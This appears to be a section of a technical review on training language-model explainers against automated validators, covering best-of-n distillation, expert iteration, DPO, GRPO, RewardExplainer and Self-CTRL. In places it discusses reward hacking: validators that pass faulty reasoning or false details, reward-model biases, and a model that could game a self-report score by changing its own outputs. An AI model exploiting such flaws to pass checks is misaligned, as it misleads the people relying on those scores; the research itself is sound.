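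The Hex experiments also compared two targets for imitation. One network learned only the move that the search chose, and another learned how often the search had tried each move. They predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. It had learned which moves were nearly as good as the best one, so its mistakes were less serious. Keeping only the top explanation discards the same kind of information, because it treats a runner-up that scored 0.01 below the winner the same as the worst candidate.

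*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to step-by-step reasoning in language models. The model writes out its reasoning for many questions, and the method fine-tunes it on the attempts that reach the correct answer, then repeats. The loop eventually stalls because questions that the model always gets wrong supply no training examples. Zelikman and colleagues therefore give the model the correct answers to those questions and ask for reasoning that leads to them. When Singh and colleagues tried such hints, they got many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning. These solutions pass because the check covers only the final answer, much as a description with a false detail can still get a high score from a simulator.

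Singh and colleagues ran a similar loop on mathematics and programming problems. Several rounds improved the model more than one did, but the gains shrank after the first couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting a small set of problems. In every round they fine-tuned the original model, as STaR does, instead of the latest version. Restarting this way made little difference on the training task but gave much better results on other tasks. Their survey of related methods includes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is a single round of the loop, and reward-ranked fine-tuning, which keeps the highest-scoring sample for each input, as best-of-n does.

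### What exact distillation would give

Suppose fine-tuning worked perfectly, so that one sample from the new explainer was as good as the best of n from the old one. Let F(s) be the probability that a single explanation of x from the original explainer scores at most s. The best of n independent samples scores at most s only if all n of them do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. After perfect distillation, that is also the probability for a single sample from π₁. The best of n samples from π₁ then scores at most s with probability

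(F(s)ⁿ)ⁿ = F(s)^(n²)

which is what the best of n² samples from the original would give. After t rounds, the exponent is n^t.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this identity. Ten rounds of best-of-2, each distilled perfectly, would match best-of-1,024 with 20 samples per input instead of 1,024. The paper tests the method on news summaries, with a separate model scoring each summary. Repeated rounds with n = 2 or n = 4 kept raising the score, while a single distillation of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off. But the effective n grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually leads to overoptimization.

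They also derive what a perfectly distilled explainer would look like. When ties and repeated samples are rare, it is

π₁(z|x) = n · π₀(z|x) · F(r(x,z))^(n−1)

With n = 50, an explanation that outscores 99% of the alternatives becomes about 31 times as likely, and one with a median score almost never appears.

The fine-tuning loss L(π) is lowest when π equals this target distribution, but Sessa and colleagues found that imitation alone raised scores less than a mixture of imitation and a policy-gradient term. When a model cannot match the target exactly, the loss penalizes it heavily for missing any output that the target often produces, but only lightly for spreading some probability over worse ones.

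Even perfect distillation only rescales the probabilities that the original explainer gives to explanations, so it can make a rare explanation common but cannot produce one that the original would never write.

### One round on 2,000 neurons

Choi and colleagues ran one round of this procedure on neuron descriptions. They sampled 50 descriptions per neuron from GPT-4o-mini for 2,000 random neurons, again treating strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate cases, and kept the top-scoring description for each case. This gave about 4,000 training targets. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for one pass through the data to write the top-scoring description from activating excerpts, and tested it on 2,000 neurons that were not used in fine-tuning.

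On these new neurons, 50 samples from the fine-tuned explainer reached the same average score as about 150 from the original. With perfect distillation, the 50 samples would have matched 2,500 (50 × 50) from the original. The team extrapolated the figure of 150 from the best-of-n scaling curve, which they had checked only up to 50 samples.

The shortfall is smaller when measured in score, because later samples add little. If scores for one neuron were normally distributed, the best explanation would be expected to score 2.25 standard deviations above the average with 50 samples, 2.65 with 150 and about 3.5 with 2,500. On this rough model, the fine-tuned explainer gained about 0.4 of the 1.25 standard deviations that perfect distillation would have added, or about a third.

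The main reason for the shortfall is that the explainer has to generalize. In the formula for π₁, the factor F(r(x,z))^(n−1) depends on how an explanation ranks for one particular neuron. For the training neurons, the simulator computed that ranking from excerpts the explainer never saw, and the training targets reflected it. For a new neuron, the explainer has only its own excerpts and the general lessons it learned in training. It might have learned from L31/N8883 to check for shared letters, but the answer there, "ab", doesn't help with a neuron that responds to something else. Choosing between two plausible descriptions of a new neuron still requires a validator, so Choi and colleagues kept sampling after fine-tuning and used the best of 25 descriptions from the new explainer for their database.

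Other causes probably contributed. Four thousand examples is a small training set, each neuron supplied only one target, and some winning explanations were chosen because they scored well by luck on the validation excerpts. Comparing the fine-tuned explainer's scores on its training neurons with its scores on new ones would show how much of the gain is lost in generalizing, but Choi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

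### A second distillation, into a different model

Next, Choi and colleagues trained a second explainer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on descriptions from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, using the best of 25 for each of 8,000 neurons from their database. The new explainer scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but the improvement was much smaller than in the first round. If both distillations had been perfect, a single description from Llama would have matched the best of 50 × 25 = 1,250 from the original GPT-4o-mini.

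The smaller gain fits the pattern Singh and colleagues saw on mathematics and programming, but it isn't a clean measurement of a second round, because the explainer was a different model, the training set had four times as many neurons, and n was 25 instead of 50. By this score, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters did better than the proprietary explainer that had supplied its training data.

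The fitted scaling curves, which have the form s(n) = s∞ − c · n^(−α), contain a surprise. If an explainer perfectly distilled the best of m samples, its best-of-n score would equal the original's best-of-mn score:

s(mn) = s∞ − (c · m^(−α)) · n^(−α)

Each distilled explainer had a higher fitted ceiling, s∞, than the explainer that supplied its training data. A curve that only started higher would have approached the same ceiling.

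One possible reason is that fine-tuning does more than reweight existing explanations. The training targets come from thousands of neurons, so the explainer may learn a kind of description from some neurons and apply it to others for which the original explainer would almost never have written it. Generalization would then produce some of the gain as well as most of the shortfall. For the second distillation, the change of model could also have raised the ceiling. Small errors in the fit could also explain some of the difference.

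All these gains are in the simulation score, which comes from the same simulator that selected the training targets. The comparison with a human expert used only the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning improved the descriptions in ways a reader would notice.

### An early test with human judges

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, had tried one round of distillation more than a year earlier, and they did compare the score with human judgements. Their explanations describe how two groups of text differ. If one group mentions a dog, a cat, a pig and a cow, and the other a phone, a laptop, a desk and a cup, a good explanation is "mentions an animal". They define the validity of an explanation z as

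V(z) = average of T(z, text) over group A − average of T(z, text) over group B

where T, between 0 and 1, is how certain a judge is that z is true of a text. V is 1 if the explanation is clearly true of every text in group A and of none in group B, and 0 if it is equally true of both. The validator computes this number with a language model as the judge. To estimate the true value, Zhong and colleagues asked three crowd workers about each text and averaged their answers.

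The team used Flan-T5, an open model from Google, as both explainer and validator. Each training problem had two groups of four texts. For each of 30,000 problems, the explainer wrote eight explanations, and the highest-scoring one became the training target. The team then fine-tuned the explainer once and tested it on text from collections it had not trained on.

| Average validity of one sampled explanation | Before | After |
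|---|---|---|
| According to the validator | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| According to crowd workers | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The validator's score rose by 0.15, to 0.37, while the human estimate rose by only 0.03, to 0.10. Much of this gap is a difference in scale, because the validator's score was already about three times the human estimate before training. At the same ratio, a score of 0.37 would correspond to a human estimate of about 0.12, which isn't far from 0.10. The human estimate covered only 200 problems, too few to say with confidence whether the ratio changed. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.02), so one round of training on validated explanations did produce somewhat better ones.

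The design could easily select a wrong explanation. The validator scored each explanation on the same eight texts that the explainer had seen, so an explanation that fitted those texts by chance could be selected. The same model also filled both roles, so the validator may have repeated the explainer's misreadings.

### Training on explanations from elsewhere

An explainer can also learn from explanations it did not write. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) trained one this way in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, an earlier version of the same project. They already listed neurons as an application, in which the explainer would compare text that activates a neuron with text that doesn't. With GPT-3's help, they collected 302 explanations, such as "loves school". They had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one and asked crowd workers to remove the texts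 that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to recover each explanation from five texts that fitted it and five that didn't. A separate validator reranked the explainer's output but did not choose its training targets, so this was not expert iteration.

On 54 classification datasets, the team checked whether any of the system's top five explanations came close to a human-written one. With the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 alone, this happened for 7% of the datasets. Reranking raised this to 31%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 61%. The full system reached 76% with the 175-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning targets made this way are correct by construction, so they don't inherit a validator's errors, but somebody has to think of the explanations first.

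Li and colleagues train an explainer on a much larger set of existing explanations. These describe features of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 131,000 features per layer. The explainer receives a feature's vector and a question such as "What does this mean at layer 12?", and learns to write the feature's label. If the explainer's vectors differ in length from the explained model's, the method also trains a linear map between them. The team held out 1,550 features for testing.

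Li and colleagues define the target as the explanation with the highest simulation score, which would make their training a distillation of best-of-n. But their labels came from Neuronpedia, a public library of feature descriptions, and they do not describe sampling several candidates for each feature and choosing among them. Their result is therefore better evidence about how well an explainer can learn from existing labels than about expert iteration.

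A language model rated from 0 to 1 how closely each new explanation matched the Neuronpedia label. The team also computed simulation scores and tested the explainers on two kinds of vector not seen in training: whole activation vectors, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences.

| Source of the explanation | Match with label | Simulation score, held-out features | Simulation score, whole activations | Simulation score, differences |
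|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia's own label | 1.00 | 0.43 | – | – |

The third row shows what an explainer could achieve by looking up the closest training example. The trained Llama does better in every column, so it has learned something that carries over to new vectors. It also does better than Qwen3-8B, especially on the unfamiliar kinds of vector, where even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the 8B Llama. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the explainer's own activations and those it explains.

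Trained on only 0.8% of the features, or 1,024 per layer, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final match with the labels and 80% of its final simulation score on held-out features. That is still about 32,000 labels. Choi and colleagues used only about 4,000 targets, but their explainer read ordinary text and didn't have to learn how to read a vector.

On held-out features, the trained Llama scored slightly higher than the labels, and the difference was statistically significant. Li and colleagues attributed this to errors in the labels. They reviewed 100 explanations with the lowest possible match rating and blamed the label in about 44% of cases and the explainer in about 27%. The rest were rating errors or features that activate too rarely to describe well. For example, one feature activates on phrases such as "rather than", but its label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational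 or algorithmic processes". The explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts".

An explainer can outperform its training labels in this way when their errors are random. Nothing in the vector for "rather than" predicts a label about algorithms, so the explainer can't learn a pattern from that mistake, and the correct labels of similar features outweigh it. The same should hold for best-of-n winners that won by luck on a few excerpts. But if a validator consistently overrates a certain kind of explanation, that kind will keep appearing among the winners, and the explainer will learn to write it.

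## Learning from accepted and rejected explanations

Best-of-n sampling and expert iteration both discard the losing explanations, although the validator has already scored them. For neuron L31/N8883, fine-tuning on the winner teaches the explainer to list word fragments, but doesn't show it that "mentions of stability, reliability or the quality of something", a reasonable guess from the same excerpts, scored only 0.08. *RIFT* (2026) likewise criticizes fine-tuning only on samples above a threshold for losing what the failures reveal about the model, and proposes training on low-scoring samples too.

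Making the winner more likely lowers the total probability of the other explanations, since the probabilities sum to 1. But the loss doesn't specifically penalize the tempting wrong ones, and an explanation that shares much of the winner's wording can even become more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of explanations for the same input, one accepted (z⁺) and one rejected (z⁻).

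### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement-learning objective with a KL penalty. Its best solution, π*, is the distribution that soft best-of-n approaches, with β in place of λ. Solving the formula for the score gives

r(x,z) = β · log[π*(z|x)/π₀(z|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x), the factor that makes the probabilities in π* sum to 1, is a sum over every possible explanation, so it is impractical to compute. But it is the same for any two explanations of the same x, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which z⁺ beats z⁻ with probability σ(r(x,z⁺) − r(x,z⁻)). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), rather than a standard deviation. The resulting loss needs no scores,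 only the pairs:

L(π) = −average of log σ(β · log[π(z⁺|x)/π₀(z⁺|x)] − β · log[π(z⁻|x)/π₀(z⁻|x)])

π₀ is a frozen copy of the explainer from before this training, so the first log ratio measures how much more likely training has made the accepted explanation, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The loss falls as the first grows relative to the second. A small β lets the explainer move much further from π₀. To bring σ up to 0.9, the first log ratio must exceed the second by 2.2 if β is 1, but by 22 if β is 0.1.

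Each update raises log π(z⁺|x) and lowers log π(z⁻|x), with a weight proportional to 1 minus the current value of σ. This value starts at 0.5, and once it reaches 0.9 the pair has a fifth of its initial weight. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the explainer still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios, so it can fall while both explanations become less likely. It also doesn't depend on how far apart the two explanations scored, so a pair with scores of 0.86 and 0.84 counts the same as a pair with scores of 0.86 and 0.01.

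### Which failures are worth learning from

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared DPO with fine-tuning on only the best explanations. Their explanations are chains of thought, and their validators test whether a model's answer depends on them, for example by inserting a mistake and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. For each question, they sampled 40 chains of thought and either fine-tuned on the best one or used DPO with the best and the worst.

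Across three models and two sets of questions, DPO raised the target score in 29 of 30 cases and fine-tuning raised it in 26. The average gains were small, at 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for fine-tuning on scales with a maximum of 1. Fine-tuning, which used only the winning explanations, achieved about two-thirds of DPO's gain.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what rejected outputs contribute during DPO. They split the loss into a part that makes accepted outputs more likely and a part that makes rejected ones less likely. At intervals during training, they measured whether each part was moving a chat model towards its final responses. On new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the accepted outputs contributed most to this movement. On prompts from a different dataset, the accepted outputs contributed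 more at first, but the rejected ones contributed more later. Wang and colleagues suggest that rejected outputs may help a model generalize, although a model's final responses are not necessarily better than its earlier ones.

An explainer probably learns more from some rejected explanations than from others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write coherent mathematical solutions with wrong answers, and used these as the rejected side of DPO pairs. On all three models they tested, this gave a better average over seven benchmarks than using ordinary wrong solutions. By analogy, the "stability" description of L31/N8883 should be a more useful rejected example than "delimited terms", because rejecting it trains the explainer not to mistake a shared spelling for a shared meaning.

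Rejected explanations that score close to the accepted one are riskier, though, because noise in the validator can reverse the order. Suppose two explanations differ by 0.02 in their true average score, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The worse explanation then scores higher about 39% of the time. If the true difference is 0.2, this happens less than 1% of the time. The most useful rejected explanations are therefore ones that look plausible but fail the test by a wide margin.

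### Pairs drawn before training

DPO moves from expert iteration towards reinforcement learning by training the explainer away from failures. In its usual offline form, however, every pair comes from samples drawn before training begins. As the explainer changes, it may start making mistakes that appear in none of the pairs. The advantage is that a slow validator can score all the samples in advance. One of the tests Sun and colleagues used takes about 20 minutes per example on a data-centre GPU, which ruled out scoring new samples during training.

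*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that offline training made models good at telling better responses from worse ones, but worse at writing responses than models trained on fresh samples. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often the samples need refreshing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and, separately, on requests from chatbot users, and compared DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy-gradient method.

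| Training | Correct answers, Math500 | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, all samples drawn beforehand | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, sampling model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, sampling model refreshed every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Refreshing every ten updates gave almost the full benefit, and on mathematics refreshing every 100 updates was enough (58.9%). If explainers behave the same way, a team could draw and score new pairs in large batches and lose little compared with continuous sampling.

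### Training RewardExplainer

RewardExplainer uses offline DPO with a single round of pairs. Its validator is the two-way edit test, which a proposed behaviour passes if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. He and colleagues build the training data in five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists behaviours that might explain the difference in reward for 4,825 pairs of responses. The explainer's warm start is supervised fine-tuning on these lists.
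2. The fine-tuned explainer writes four lists for each of 4,000 pairs of responses, and the method removes duplicates.
3. A language model checks that each behaviour is clear in the higher-scoring response and weak or absent in the other, and picks out short phrases as evidence.
4. GPT-5.4-mini makes the two edits, centred on those phrases, and the reward model scores the results.
5. For each pair of responses, the behaviours that pass in both directions form the accepted list, and an equal number of the others form the rejected list. DPO then trains on these pairs of lists, with β = 0.1.

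In one example, the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. It gave 4.8 to a worked solution ending in v = 24 and 2.4 to a bare answer of v = 4. The explainer proposed that the model gives higher rewards to step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its reward by 1.3, and removing them from the worked solution lowered its reward by 3.6, so the proposed behaviour passed validation.

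He and colleagues do not report how many edits the training data required. If every list contained three behaviours, as in their evaluation, the maximum would be 4,000 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96,000 edits. Removing duplicates and unsuitable behaviours would reduce that number.

### Results on three reward models

For evaluation, each explainer named three behaviours for each of 300 new response pairs. A different model, GPT-5-mini, made the edits. In a separate preference-prediction test, a language model read one behaviour and both responses, in random order, and chose the response that should score higher if only that behaviour mattered. The table shows each explainer after the warm start and after DPO.

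| Reward model | Explainer | Passed both edits | Preference prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Qwen3-4B | 32.33% → 48.44% | 73.56% → 91.56% |
| FsfairX | Qwen3-8B | 31.78% → 44.44% | 72.56% → 89.33% |
| FsfairX | Gemma4-12B | 33.00% → 45.44% | 76.44% → 89.78% |
| Skywork | Qwen3-4B | 27.14% → 41.43% | 60.78% → 86.19% |
| Skywork | Qwen3-8B | 25.46% → 39.04% | 62.79% → 84.11% |
| Skywork | Gemma4-12B | 27.66% → 38.04% | 62.97% → 82.20% |
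| RM-Mistral | Qwen3-4B | 37.96% → 42.86% | 78.47% → 86.84% |
| RM-Mistral | Qwen3-8B | 35.89% → 45.32% | 75.25% → 87.53% |
| RM-Mistral | Gemma4-12B | 39.89% → 45.31% | 80.22% → 87.95% |

DPO improved both measures in all nine combinations, and every trained explainer did better than GPT-4o, which had written the warm-start lists. Larger explainers had no clear advantage. Training Qwen3-4B on RM-Mistral with three different random seeds gave pass rates between 42.9% and 44.5%, so variation between seeds explains little of the improvement.

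Even so, more than half of the behaviours failed. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, a quarter of the behaviours would pass in both directions by chance. He et al. made random edits only to compare rewriting quality, so the actual pass rate for irrelevant edits is unknown.

Much of the improvement may come from describing the two responses more accurately. If we assume that a behaviour can pass only if it points to the right response in the prediction test, we can calculate how many of the behaviours that did so also passed both edits. For Qwen3-4B, this share rose from about 44% to 53% on FsfairX, but only from 45% to 48% on Skywork and from 48% to 49% on RM-Mistral. On this rough calculation, the explainer mostly learned to name real differences in the right direction and improved less at picking the differences that affect the reward.

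The experiment also can't show how much the rejected lists contributed. The warm-start explainer learned from GPT-4o's lists, which no reward model had checked, so the DPO stage added validated behaviours and failures at once. He and colleagues did not fine-tune an explainer on the accepted lists alone. In the chain-of-thought experiments, such training gave about two-thirds of the gain from DPO, but the share could be quite different here.

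### Grading with the training test

The pass rate comes from the same kind of test used to build the training data, with the same reward model. Because this test used new responses and a different editor, it is unlikely that the explainer merely memorized its training pairs or exploited quirks of GPT-5.4-mini. The result could still depend on flaws that both editors share.

One published edit shows such a flaw. The proposed behaviour was inviting the user to specify a type of wave. The editor added this invitation in place of an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the reward rose by 2.5. Removing the invitation from the other response lowered the reward by only 0.3. The behaviour counts as a full success, although much of the 2.5 increase may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

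In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error on the reward model FsfairX. They added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. In one case the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to restore the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the two rewrites, since both have correct spelling.

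Requiring success in both directions gives some of the same protection, because an editor that always tidies the text makes additions more likely to pass but removals more likely to fail. Neither method helps with side effects that reverse along with the edit, such as changes in length, so many unrelated explanations could pass if the reward model gives longer responses higher scores.

A different test might also give a different result. When Sun et al. trained models on the test that inserts mistakes, scores on a test that paraphrases the reasoning fell in 8 of 12 cases. He et al. used a language model, with no human checks, to rate the quality of the explanations. Its average rating for Qwen3-4B on FsfairX rose from 1.33 to 1.65 out of 2.

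The best evidence from outside the edit test comes from He and colleagues' use of the explanations to improve the reward models. They used the explanations to identify likely biases, such as a preference for padded answers, and trained the models to resist them. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8% with this targeted data, compared with 74.8% with the same amount of ordinary preference data. Skywork reached 78.0% with the targeted data and 77.6% with the ordinary data. The explanations were useful for at least some reward models, but the benefit may owe little to DPO, because He and colleagues kept only behaviours that had passed both edits and did not repeat the procedure with behaviours from GPT-4o or the warm-start explainer.

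## Policy-gradient training against a fixed validator

RewardExplainer's DPO stage learned from explanations that He and colleagues had collected and tested in advance. In policy-gradient training, the explainer writes new explanations at every step, the validator scores them, and the optimizer uses the scores to slightly update the explainer's weights. In the simplest version, the validator stays fixed.

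### Getting a gradient from a score

A neural network usually learns by following a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight affects the quantity being optimized. Computing the gradient requires every step from the weights to that quantity to be smooth, and sampling text is not a smooth step. A tiny change in the explainer's weights might raise the probability of the word "stability" from 0.30 to 0.31, but a sampled explanation either contains the word or doesn't. The score of a given text therefore has no useful derivative with respect to the weights.

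The expected score does have one. For an input x, it is

J = Σ π(z|x) · r(x,z)

where the sum runs over every possible explanation z. A fixed validator always gives the same text the same score, so the weights affect J only through the probabilities. Writing ∇ for the gradient,

∇J = Σ r(x,z) · ∇π(z|x)

Summing over every possible text is impractical, but the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π · ∇log π, so

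∇J = Σ π(z|x) · r(x,z) · ∇log π(z|x) = average of r(x,z) · ∇log π(z|x)

The policy gradient is an average over explanations that the explainer writes, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. The factor ∇log π(z|x) is the direction that makes z more likely, the same direction supervised fine-tuning follows when z is the target. The validator only has to return a number, so it can be a proprietary model or a procedure that edits a text and runs a reward model on the result.

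Each explanation gets a single score, and because log π(z|x) is a sum over tokens, that score multiplies every token's contribution to the gradient. In the winning description of L31/N8883, the stray fragments "aty" and "EB" are weighted by the same score as "ab". Over many samples, training should not consistently make a detail more or less likely if it doesn't affect the score, so a false detail that the validator doesn't penalize can survive.

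### The baseline and the group advantage

All five descriptions of L31/N8883 have positive scores, so the formula above pushes up the probability of each one, even the one that scored 0.01. This does no harm with enough samples, because better descriptions get larger pushes and the probabilities must sum to 1. With only a few, the update depends heavily on which descriptions happened to be sampled.

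Subtracting a baseline b, the same for every explanation of x, reduces this noise:

∇J = average of (r(x,z) − b) · ∇log π(z|x)

Subtracting a baseline from the scores doesn't change the average gradient, because the average of ∇log π is Σ∇π, the gradient of a sum that always equals 1, which is 0. If a neuron's descriptions all score between 0.80 and 0.86, subtracting a baseline of 0.83 removes the large positive weight they share and leaves the small differences between them.

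Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the score. This network is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, removes it. GRPO samples a group of n outputs for the same input, uses their average score as the baseline, and divides by the standard deviation of their scores:

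Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Aᵢ is the advantage of output i. It depends entirely on the other samples in the group, so GRPO often uses many more samples per input than PPO does (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per input.

Using the group mean as the baseline slightly shrinks the average gradient, by a factor of (n − 1)/n, because the mean includes each sample's own score. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. It gives a neuron whose candidates score between 0.02 and 0.06 as much influence as one whose candidates score between 0.1 and 0.9. This helps if the small differences are real, but if they are noise in the validator, it amplifies the noise.

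### Clipping and the KL penalty

Sampling and scoring are slow, so PPO and GRPO can make several updates with the same batch of outputs. After the first update, however, the outputs no longer come from the current explainer. Both methods correct for this with the ratio ρ, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the explainer wrote it, and maximize

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

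The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. In its experiments, *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so ρ was always 1 and the clip had no effect.

Clipping limits how far the explainer moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole of training. A validator gives meaningful scores only for the kinds of text on which people have checked it, and the penalty makes it costly for the explainer to leave that territory. Ignoring clipping, the GRPO update for one input is

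(1/n) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π(zᵢ|x) − β · ∇KL(π‖π₀)

The original version also averages over the tokens in each output, so each token in a long explanation contributes less to the gradient. To estimate the KL divergence, GRPO computes u − log u − 1 for each token, where u is the token's probability under π₀ divided by its current probability. This is 0 for a token whose probability hasn't changed, 0.19 for one that has become twice as likely and 0.31 for one that has become half as likely.

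Dividing the scores by their standard deviation s and then applying a penalty of β gives the same update direction as leaving the scores alone and applying a penalty of β · s. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalty for L31/N8883, where s is 0.32, is equivalent to 0.013 on the original scale. For a neuron with an s of 0.02, it is only 0.0008. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the score, for neurons whose explanations receive the most similar scores.

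### The same five descriptions under two updates

Expert iteration and GRPO both add up ∇log π over the sampled explanations and differ in the weight each one gets. For L31/N8883, the mean score is 0.254 and the standard deviation is 0.317, which gives these weights:

| Description | Score | Weight in expert iteration | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimited terms | 0.04 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Certain capital letters | 0.28 | 0 | 0.08 |
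| Word fragments such as "ab" | 0.86 | 1 | 1.91 |
| Technical information | 0.01 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Stability or quality | 0.08 | 0 | −0.55 |

Expert iteration and GRPO both mainly raise the probability of the description that lists word fragments. GRPO also directly lowers the probability of the three that guessed a topic or a format, and leaves the one about capital letters almost unchanged. Its weights sum to 0, so a stock opening shared by all five descriptions would get little or no net reinforcement. Expert iteration would make that opening more likely, along with everything else in the winning description.

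Expert iteration also ignores how far the winner outscores the other samples. On average, its first small update in each round is proportional to a policy gradient with reward F(r)^(n−1), the same factor as in the formula for perfect distillation. Here F(r) is the share of the explainer's outputs that score no higher than r. With n = 5, an explanation that outscores 90% of the alternatives gets a reward of 0.66, whether it beats them by 0.01 or by 0.5. GRPO uses the scores themselves, so the winner in a group gets a larger advantage relative to the runner-up when it wins by a wide margin than when it wins narrowly.

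The methods diverge further after that first update. Expert iteration keeps training on descriptions selected from the old explainer's samples until the next round, while policy-gradient training samples from the new explainer, so the validator scores its new mistakes. If the new explainer begins to describe every neuron as a list of word fragments, the next batch will include bad descriptions of that kind, and they will get negative advantages.

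*DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of fresh samples separately from that of negative weights. It trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on correct solutions to mathematics problems, sampled either from the starting model or from the current one. The two versions did about equally well early on, but fresh samples were clearly better later, once the current model had diverged from the starting model. This agrees with what Lanchantin and colleagues found for DPO. Part of the advantage of policy gradients over ordinary expert iteration could therefore come from sampling from the current model more often, which expert iteration can also do.

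### Self-CTRL on biased coins

In Self-CTRL, Pres and colleagues use a GRPO-style update to make a model's account of its own behaviour predict what it does. Their simplest task, which has a correct answer, uses 100 invented named coins with biases between 0.1 and 0.9. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sequences of 100 flips for each coin. For 50 of the coins, they also trained it to state the probability of heads in a short Python function. The model learned to produce heads at suitable rates, but it couldn't reliably state the biases of the other 50 coins.

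Reinforcement learning then used 40 of those 50. For each coin, the model wrote ten candidate functions and, in a separate conversation, a sequence of flips. A candidate that stated a probability p was scored against a sequence with h heads and t tails by

r = [h · log p + t · log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

If the sequence has 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The best answer is always the model's own rate of heads, so training needs no list of true biases.

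The model could also raise this score by changing its flips to match its statements. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues saved sequences the model produced before reinforcement learning and penalized the model if those sequences became less likely. This is a KL penalty on the behaviour, averaged over the starting model's outputs, and it leaves the stated biases free to change.

They measured the result with

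R² = 1 − Σ(p̂ − p)² / Σ(p − p̄)²

where p̂ is the stated bias, p is the rate of heads in the model's own flips and p̄ is the average of p over the coins. As with FVE, always guessing the average gives 0. On the 40 training coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the ten held-out coins, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Since the true biases of those ten are evenly spaced, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15, down from about 0.22, so the statements are still rough.

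A comparison model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the held-out ten. Rewarding agreement with the model's own flips therefore worked about as well on new coins as supplying correct answers. Ten coins and one training run are too few to interpret the difference between 0.64 and 0.62.

### Self-CTRL on refusal rules

In the second task, the explanation is a two- or three-sentence rule describing what the model will and will refuse to write for a category of request, and under what conditions. Training used 756 requests. For each one, Llama wrote eight candidate rules, and eight judges compared each rule with the model's most likely response to the request. The judges were copies of the original Llama with different instructions. Four judges each followed a different ethical theory (utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics), and the other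 four each rejected one of these theories. Each judge gave a probability that the response followed the rule, and the rule's score was the average of these probabilities.

The panel is meant to catch vague rules such as "be safe". If such a rule splits the eight judges evenly, it scores 0.5, while a precise rule that they all accept scores 1. But the average doesn't penalize vagueness itself, so a vague rule that every judge accepts also scores 1. For this reason, Pres and colleagues also grouped the requests into ten broad categories with little overlap and asked for concrete, testable criteria. They do not report how much the panel contributed beyond these changes.

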